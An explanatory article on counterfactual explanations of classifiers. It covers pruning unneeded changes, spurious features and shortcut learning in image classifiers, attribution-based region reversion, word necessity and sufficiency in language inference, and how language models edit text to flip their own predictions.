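The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. Values near 1 are normal and much higher values indicate outliers. Markou and colleagues calculate it among the counterfactuals themselves, so it doesn't directly measure distance from real people. Under the age rule, age can't decrease.

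CEM and FCx fit the expected trade-off, since FCx changes more features and does better on every other measure. But DiCE changes fewer features than FCx and has a slightly better outlier factor, while C-CHVAE changes the most features and has by far the worst outlier factor. The generators also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show the effect of pruning the same counterfactuals. The feature counts also warrant some caution, because on a larger census dataset CEM changes an average of 0.51 features with 87% validity, although a valid counterfactual must change at least one.

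Whether pruning makes a counterfactual less realistic depends on the rule used to judge realism. Reverting age can never violate the rule in the table, because it restores the person's actual age. If a generator has made someone younger unnecessarily, pruning makes the counterfactual both sparser and more realistic. Markou and colleagues also test a second rule, that age must rise if education does. If a counterfactual raises both and the model ignores age, reverting age leaves the prediction unchanged but breaks this rule. Reverting education as well might satisfy the rule, but the prediction may depend on the increase in education.

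The likelihood limit in PAR is one way to handle such cases, since it blocks reversions that would make the input too unlikely. Sabu and colleagues report that higher plausibility often means moving further from the query. The limit also means that a change can survive even if the decision doesn't depend on it. In the loan example, the two extra years of age might survive because a 30-year-old with the new savings and income would be too rare, while the higher income survives because the bank would otherwise reject the application. A program that prunes this way should record which check blocked each reversion, or a reader may think the bank requires the age change.

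## Image and language classifiers, and the two meanings of "spurious"

In the lending examples, each change was to a named feature, such as income or age, and could be undone without altering the rest of the application. With a photograph or a sentence, we first have to decide what counts as a change. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained an image classifier for which this is fairly easy. It judges whether the person in a photograph is smiling, and every photograph has a watermark in the lower right corner.

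The watermark has nothing to do with smiling, but its opacity predicts the label. In one version of the data, 98% of the smiling people have a strong watermark and 98% of the others have a faint one. The 800 training images include only eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling faces with a strong one. The classifier, a standard network called ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 94.0% on the 200 validation images, which have the same correlation. On 19,400 test images in which all four combinations of smile and watermark were equally common, its accuracy was 51.3%, and only 7.3% for the worst combination. A model that used only the watermark would score 98% on the validation images and 50% on the test images, so this one must have made little use of the mouth.

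Delzer and Bender show two counterfactuals for unsmiling faces, both targeting the class "smiling". One changes the mouth to a smile, while the other strengthens the watermark and leaves the mouth unchanged. Delzer and Bender call the first a true counterfactual because it changes the feature that should determine the class, and the second a false one because it does not.

They also use false counterfactuals to repair the classifier, with a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

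1. A generator makes four counterfactuals for each training and validation image. It tries to change a single feature each time, and a different one in each counterfactual.
2. An "oracle" judges whether the person's expression has really changed. The oracle is a second classifier, trained on data without the correlation, and stands in for a human expert.
3. If the expression is the same, the counterfactual is false. It joins the training data with its original label, while true counterfactuals are discarded.
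4. The classifier's last layer trains again on the enlarged data.

On the smile data, this raised test accuracy to 79.6% overall and 51.2% for the worst combination. Of the five correction methods in the study, CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of nine dataset versions. It failed on one version of a breast-cancer dataset, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

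### Spurious changes and spurious features

In research on such shortcuts, a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the data but should not determine it. A model that has learned the shortcut responds to the feature, whereas a spurious change never affects the predicted class. The watermark is therefore a spurious feature, but strengthening it can be a necessary change. If a valid counterfactual changes only the watermark, by making it stronger, then making it faint again restores the class "not smiling".

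Suppose a counterfactual adds a smile and also strengthens the watermark. Four classifiers could all accept it as "smiling" and still assign different roles to the two changes:

| The classifier answers "smiling" if | Mouth change | Watermark change |
|---|---|---|
| the mouth smiles | necessary | spurious |
| the watermark is strong | spurious | necessary |
| either is true | contributory | contributory |
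| both are true | necessary | necessary |

In the second row, the change to the spurious feature is necessary, and the change to the feature that should matter is spurious. Someone who sees the new smile could easily mistake this classifier for the first one.

The roles describe how a classifier uses features. Judging whether it should use them that way requires knowledge of the task. The oracle's label for this counterfactual doesn't help with either question, because it would be "true" for all four classifiers now that the person is smiling. Delzer and Bender describe the share of true counterfactuals as a measure of a classifier's quality, but this share could overstate the quality if the generator often changed the mouth and the watermark together. The generator's tendency to make single changes reduces this risk. In individual cases, restoring the original watermark and running the classifier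 again would show whether the prediction depended on the watermark change.

A strong correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model relies on it. Delzer and Bender trained another classifier, this one to recognise blond hair, on data where gender was as strongly correlated with the label as the watermark had been. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 72.7%, far above the smile classifier's 51.3%. They expected this because gender is a more complex feature than a watermark and so harder to exploit as a shortcut.

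### Why reversion is harder for images

The watermark is easy to restore because the researchers added it, but a smile is harder to undo because a generator that adds one may alter the lips, cheeks and eyes, and slightly shift the colours everywhere else. The photographs measure 128 by 128 pixels, so up to 16,384 pixels can change, which would give over 134 million pairs to test. Reverting single pixels would also reveal little. One pixel rarely decides the class, so almost every change would turn out not to be necessary, even though the changes together flip the class.

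A practical test therefore has to revert whole regions, and each region's role depends on where its borders are drawn. If a classifier recognises a smile from either corner of the mouth, the change to the whole mouth is necessary, but the change to each half is only contributory.

The changes are also entangled. Restoring the old mouth but leaving the raised cheeks produces a face that wouldn't appear in a real photograph. If the classifier then returns to "not smiling", the new mouth may have been necessary, or the classifier may have reacted to the odd combination or to a visible seam. Delzer and Bender note that deep networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike real data. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, in which barely visible noise changes the class. Removing all the noise restores the original class, so the noise as a whole is necessary, but it doesn't correspond to any feature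 a person could recognise.

### Finding the region that flips the class

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, use attribution to choose which region to revert. Their method has four steps:

1. A cycle-GAN, a network that translates images of one class into another, turns a real image of class i into a counterfactual of class j. The pair is rejected if the classifier gives class j a probability below 0.8.
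2. An attribution method scores every pixel, with one image of the pair as the reference for the other.
3. The pixels with the highest scores form a mask. Inside the mask, the program copies the real image into the counterfactual, which produces a hybrid.
4. The classifier rates the hybrid. The more of class i's probability returns, the more the region matters.

For example, the paired version of Integrated Gradients gives pixel k the score

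(x_C − x_R)ₖ × ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ(x_R + α(x_C − x_R)) / ∂xₖ dα,

where x_R is the real image, x_C is the counterfactual and fⱼ is the probability of class j. The first factor is 0 if the pixel is the same in both images, so unchanged pixels always score 0. The usual reference is a black image, which can give high scores to pixels that the counterfactual doesn't change.

Copying the real image back is reversion applied to a region. If the hybrid returns to class i, the changes inside the mask are necessary when taken together. However, the rule for choosing the final mask doesn't require this. It minimises the size of the mask minus the probability regained. Suppose there are two classes, size is measured as a share of the image, and class i has a probability of 0.05 in the counterfactual. One mask covers 5% of the image and raises this probability to 0.45, and another covers 30% and raises it to 0.65.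 The first scores −0.35 and the second −0.30, so the rule chooses the first, although only the second restores the original class.

Eckstein and colleagues compare attribution methods by plotting the regained probability against the size of the mask and taking the area under the curve. This area, the DAC score, is close to 1 if a small region restores most of the probability. The table shows this score for DeepLift, which compares a network's activations for two images. The "Difference" method ranks pixels by how much they changed.

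| Dataset | DeepLift, counterfactual as reference | DeepLift, ordinary | Difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A (odd or even number of triangles) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B (which of three shapes is missing) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Ordinary DeepLift is at a disadvantage here, because copying back a pixel that never changed has no effect. The simple difference is a fairer comparison, and DeepLift with the counterfactual as reference beats it only on Synapses, by 0.79 to 0.63. That dataset contains electron microscope images from fruit-fly brains, classified by neurotransmitter, which human experts can't identify from the images. The gap in scores suggests that the largest visible changes in these counterfactuals were often not the ones that affected the classifier's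 output most. GradCAM, another attribution method, beats the difference on the two Disc datasets when it uses the counterfactual, scoring 0.95 on both, but does worse than the difference on the other two.

A successful swap doesn't show that the changes outside the mask are spurious. In the loan example, reverting income alone led to rejection, but savings and defaults still contributed to the approval. To test whether a region is sufficient, one would have to copy it the other way, from the counterfactual into the real image. Disc-A follows the parity rule, so if a counterfactual adds three triangles, the swap would find a necessary region but wouldn't reveal that adding one would have been enough.

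Eckstein and colleagues close gaps in the mask and blur its edges to reduce seams, which also reverts some pixels that the attribution did not select. Their method needs a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, so six classes require 15 and 200 classes would require 19,900. It gives no explanation for images whose translation fails, and it can't handle classes that look too different, such as mice and trees.

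### Replacing image features one at a time

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, avoid generating images. They start with an image that a network has misclassified and alter the network's internal description of it, a grid of features from the last convolutional layer. Their program dampens the area around each grid position and records how far the prediction falls:

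score of a position = prediction with all features − prediction with that position dampened.

The program then replaces the feature with the highest score. The replacement comes from a set of 20 correctly classified images and must resemble the old feature and make the correct class more likely. The program recalculates the scores and repeats the process until the classification is correct or 100 rounds have passed.

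The score that Zhang and colleagues call an approximate Shapley value uses only one of the many combinations that a Shapley value averages over. If two positions support the wrong class and either would be enough on its own, as with lender B's two changes, dampening one has little effect, so both score close to zero.

The program stops as soon as the classification is correct, so the last replacement is always necessary, provided that no position is replaced twice. Undoing it would return the features to their state in the previous round, when the classification was still wrong. A later replacement may make an earlier one superfluous, and the method has no step that undoes superfluous replacements. Reverting the replacements one at a time, as in the pruning of loan counterfactuals, would require one more run of the network's final layers for each replacement.

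The experiments used photographs of 200 bird species and of many dog breeds. In one case, the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner, and the maps linked the wrong answer to the head and the correct one to the feet. Zhang and colleagues tested such maps by blurring an image's pixels, starting with the highlighted ones, or by restoring them to a blurred image in the same order, while tracking the classifier's score. On the bird photographs with a ResNet-50 network, their method did best on both tests. With a VGG-16 network, it scored 34.25 on the restoring test, compared with 39.26 for the best competitor. Both tests evaluate the maps and do not check whether each replacement was needed.

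### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Language adds a complication, because a word can be called spurious even though a correct answer depends on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such words from irrelevant ones by two probabilities, which they take from the theory of causation. For a word w and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word replaced w, given that the text contains w and has the label y.
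- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting w would produce y, given that the text lacks w and has a different label.

One of their examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In the first sentence, a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time". The second is "The differential will not grow", so the label is contradiction.

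To estimate the probability of necessity, Joshi and colleagues suggest replacing "not" with words generated by a language model. If the model generates "also", "soon", "certainly", "surely" and "never" with equal probability, the probability of necessity is 4/5, because only "never" preserves the contradiction.

Sufficiency requires other sentence pairs, ones without "not" and without a contradiction. If the first sentence is "A man is reading a newspaper", two possible second sentences are:

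- "The man is reading" follows from the first sentence. Adding "not" makes it a contradiction.
- "The man is waiting for a train" is neutral. Adding "not" leaves it neutral.

The word "not" therefore produces a contradiction only when it negates something that the first sentence supports. Both probabilities depend on the context, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. They also mention a pair in which "not" is hardly necessary because the contradiction comes from the word "angrily". The first sentence describes a woman as happy, and in the second she angrily remarks that something will not work.

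Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Spurious features fall into two groups. Irrelevant features, such as the name "Spielberg" in a film review, have low probabilities of both sufficiency and necessity. Others, such as the word "not", have a low probability of sufficiency but a high probability of necessity. They admit that the definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

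These probabilities are about the correct label, whereas the role of a change is about the model's prediction. If replacing "Spielberg" flips the prediction, the change is necessary in the resulting counterfactual, and the model is at fault because the correct label stays the same. If replacing "not" flips the prediction in the differential example, the change is also necessary, but the model is behaving as it should. A model is faulty if it predicts "contradiction" in the opposite test, where "not" is added to the neutral sentence about the train.

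To test for this fault on a larger scale, researchers must keep the spurious feature fixed while the correct label varies, which requires changing other words. Joshi and colleagues show how much those other words can affect a model's score. Models often predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow, the model RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time on one test set and 56.2% on another. The harder set includes constructions, such as the passive voice, that are rare in the easier one. The model's lower score on the harder set may therefore reflect trouble with grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

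*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) takes the other approach and tries to change the shortcut alone. In its mathematics problems, the shortcut is a sentence that states an opinion, which a program can replace or delete exactly. Changing gender signals in a text is harder. The editor has to leave everything else as it is, even awkward phrasing, and can declare an edit infeasible. A language model then judges the rewrite, and automatic checks follow. One allows the rewrite to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original, so it would not catch most unneeded edits by itself.

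### Unneeded edits by language models

Language models can also write counterfactuals for their own predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that changes "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit replaces all three descriptions. If the model goes by the majority of them, replacing any two is enough to change its prediction, and all three are contributory.

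Classifying six partly reverted versions would show each feature's role, but two of them describe the film as engaging and then state that it failed to engage the audience. These two texts, like the face with the old mouth and the new cheeks, differ from the inputs the model normally classifies.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs, and measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For the largest model in each of two families, the share was 50% to 59%, and the edits flipped the model's own prediction in 87% to 94% of cases. Some of the edits outside the marked words were probably unneeded, but a model may rely on words that people consider irrelevant. It also may not need every edit to the marked words.

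This measure can be misleading when a model is asked to name the decisive words first and then edit only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this instruction raised the share of edits on marked evidence from 54% to 60% but lowered the share of successful flips from 94% to 83%. The edits looked more sensible to people but explained the model's behaviour less reliably.

The amount of rewriting also varies between models. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) used descriptions of people who need a yes-or-no decision, for example about a loan. Three models produced valid counterfactuals in 84% to 86% of cases, but the average edit distance ranged from 14% to 32% of the text's length. The larger edits may contain more unneeded changes, although each model was explaining its own decisions, and some may have needed larger edits.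 The paper also found that a model may classify the same counterfactual differently if the earlier conversation is still in its context, so a reversion test should present each version in a new conversation.

The clearest evidence of excessive edits comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which used short descriptions based on two to four features. The researchers obtained each model's prediction for every combination of feature values, so they knew the nearest valid counterfactual. When not told to keep edits small, the models found it only 2.89% of the time on average. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, 46% of its counterfactuals set the area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors all to their maximum values.

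These figures don't separate unneeded changes from needed changes that went too far. The existing data could be used to separate them without querying the model again, because the combinations already include every partly reverted house. With four features, looking up at most 16 predictions would show the role of every change.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a text repeatedly until a separate classifier changes its prediction. It stops at the first success because further rounds can add unnecessary edits or reverse the change in prediction. The successful version may still contain unnecessary edits from earlier rounds or from the last one.

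Some versions of iFlip give the language model a list of the words with the highest attribution scores after each failed attempt, while others give it only the classifier's confidence. If attribution helped the model avoid unneeded edits, its texts should stay closer to the originals. Wang and colleagues measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Across three language models and four tasks, using SHAP attribution scores never changed the similarity by more than 0.02 compared with using confidence alone, and SHAP was ahead in only three of the 12 comparisons. This measure is rough, because it can stay high when a rewrite replaces many words with synonyms. Reverting the edits one at a time would show more directly whether the attribution scores had helped.
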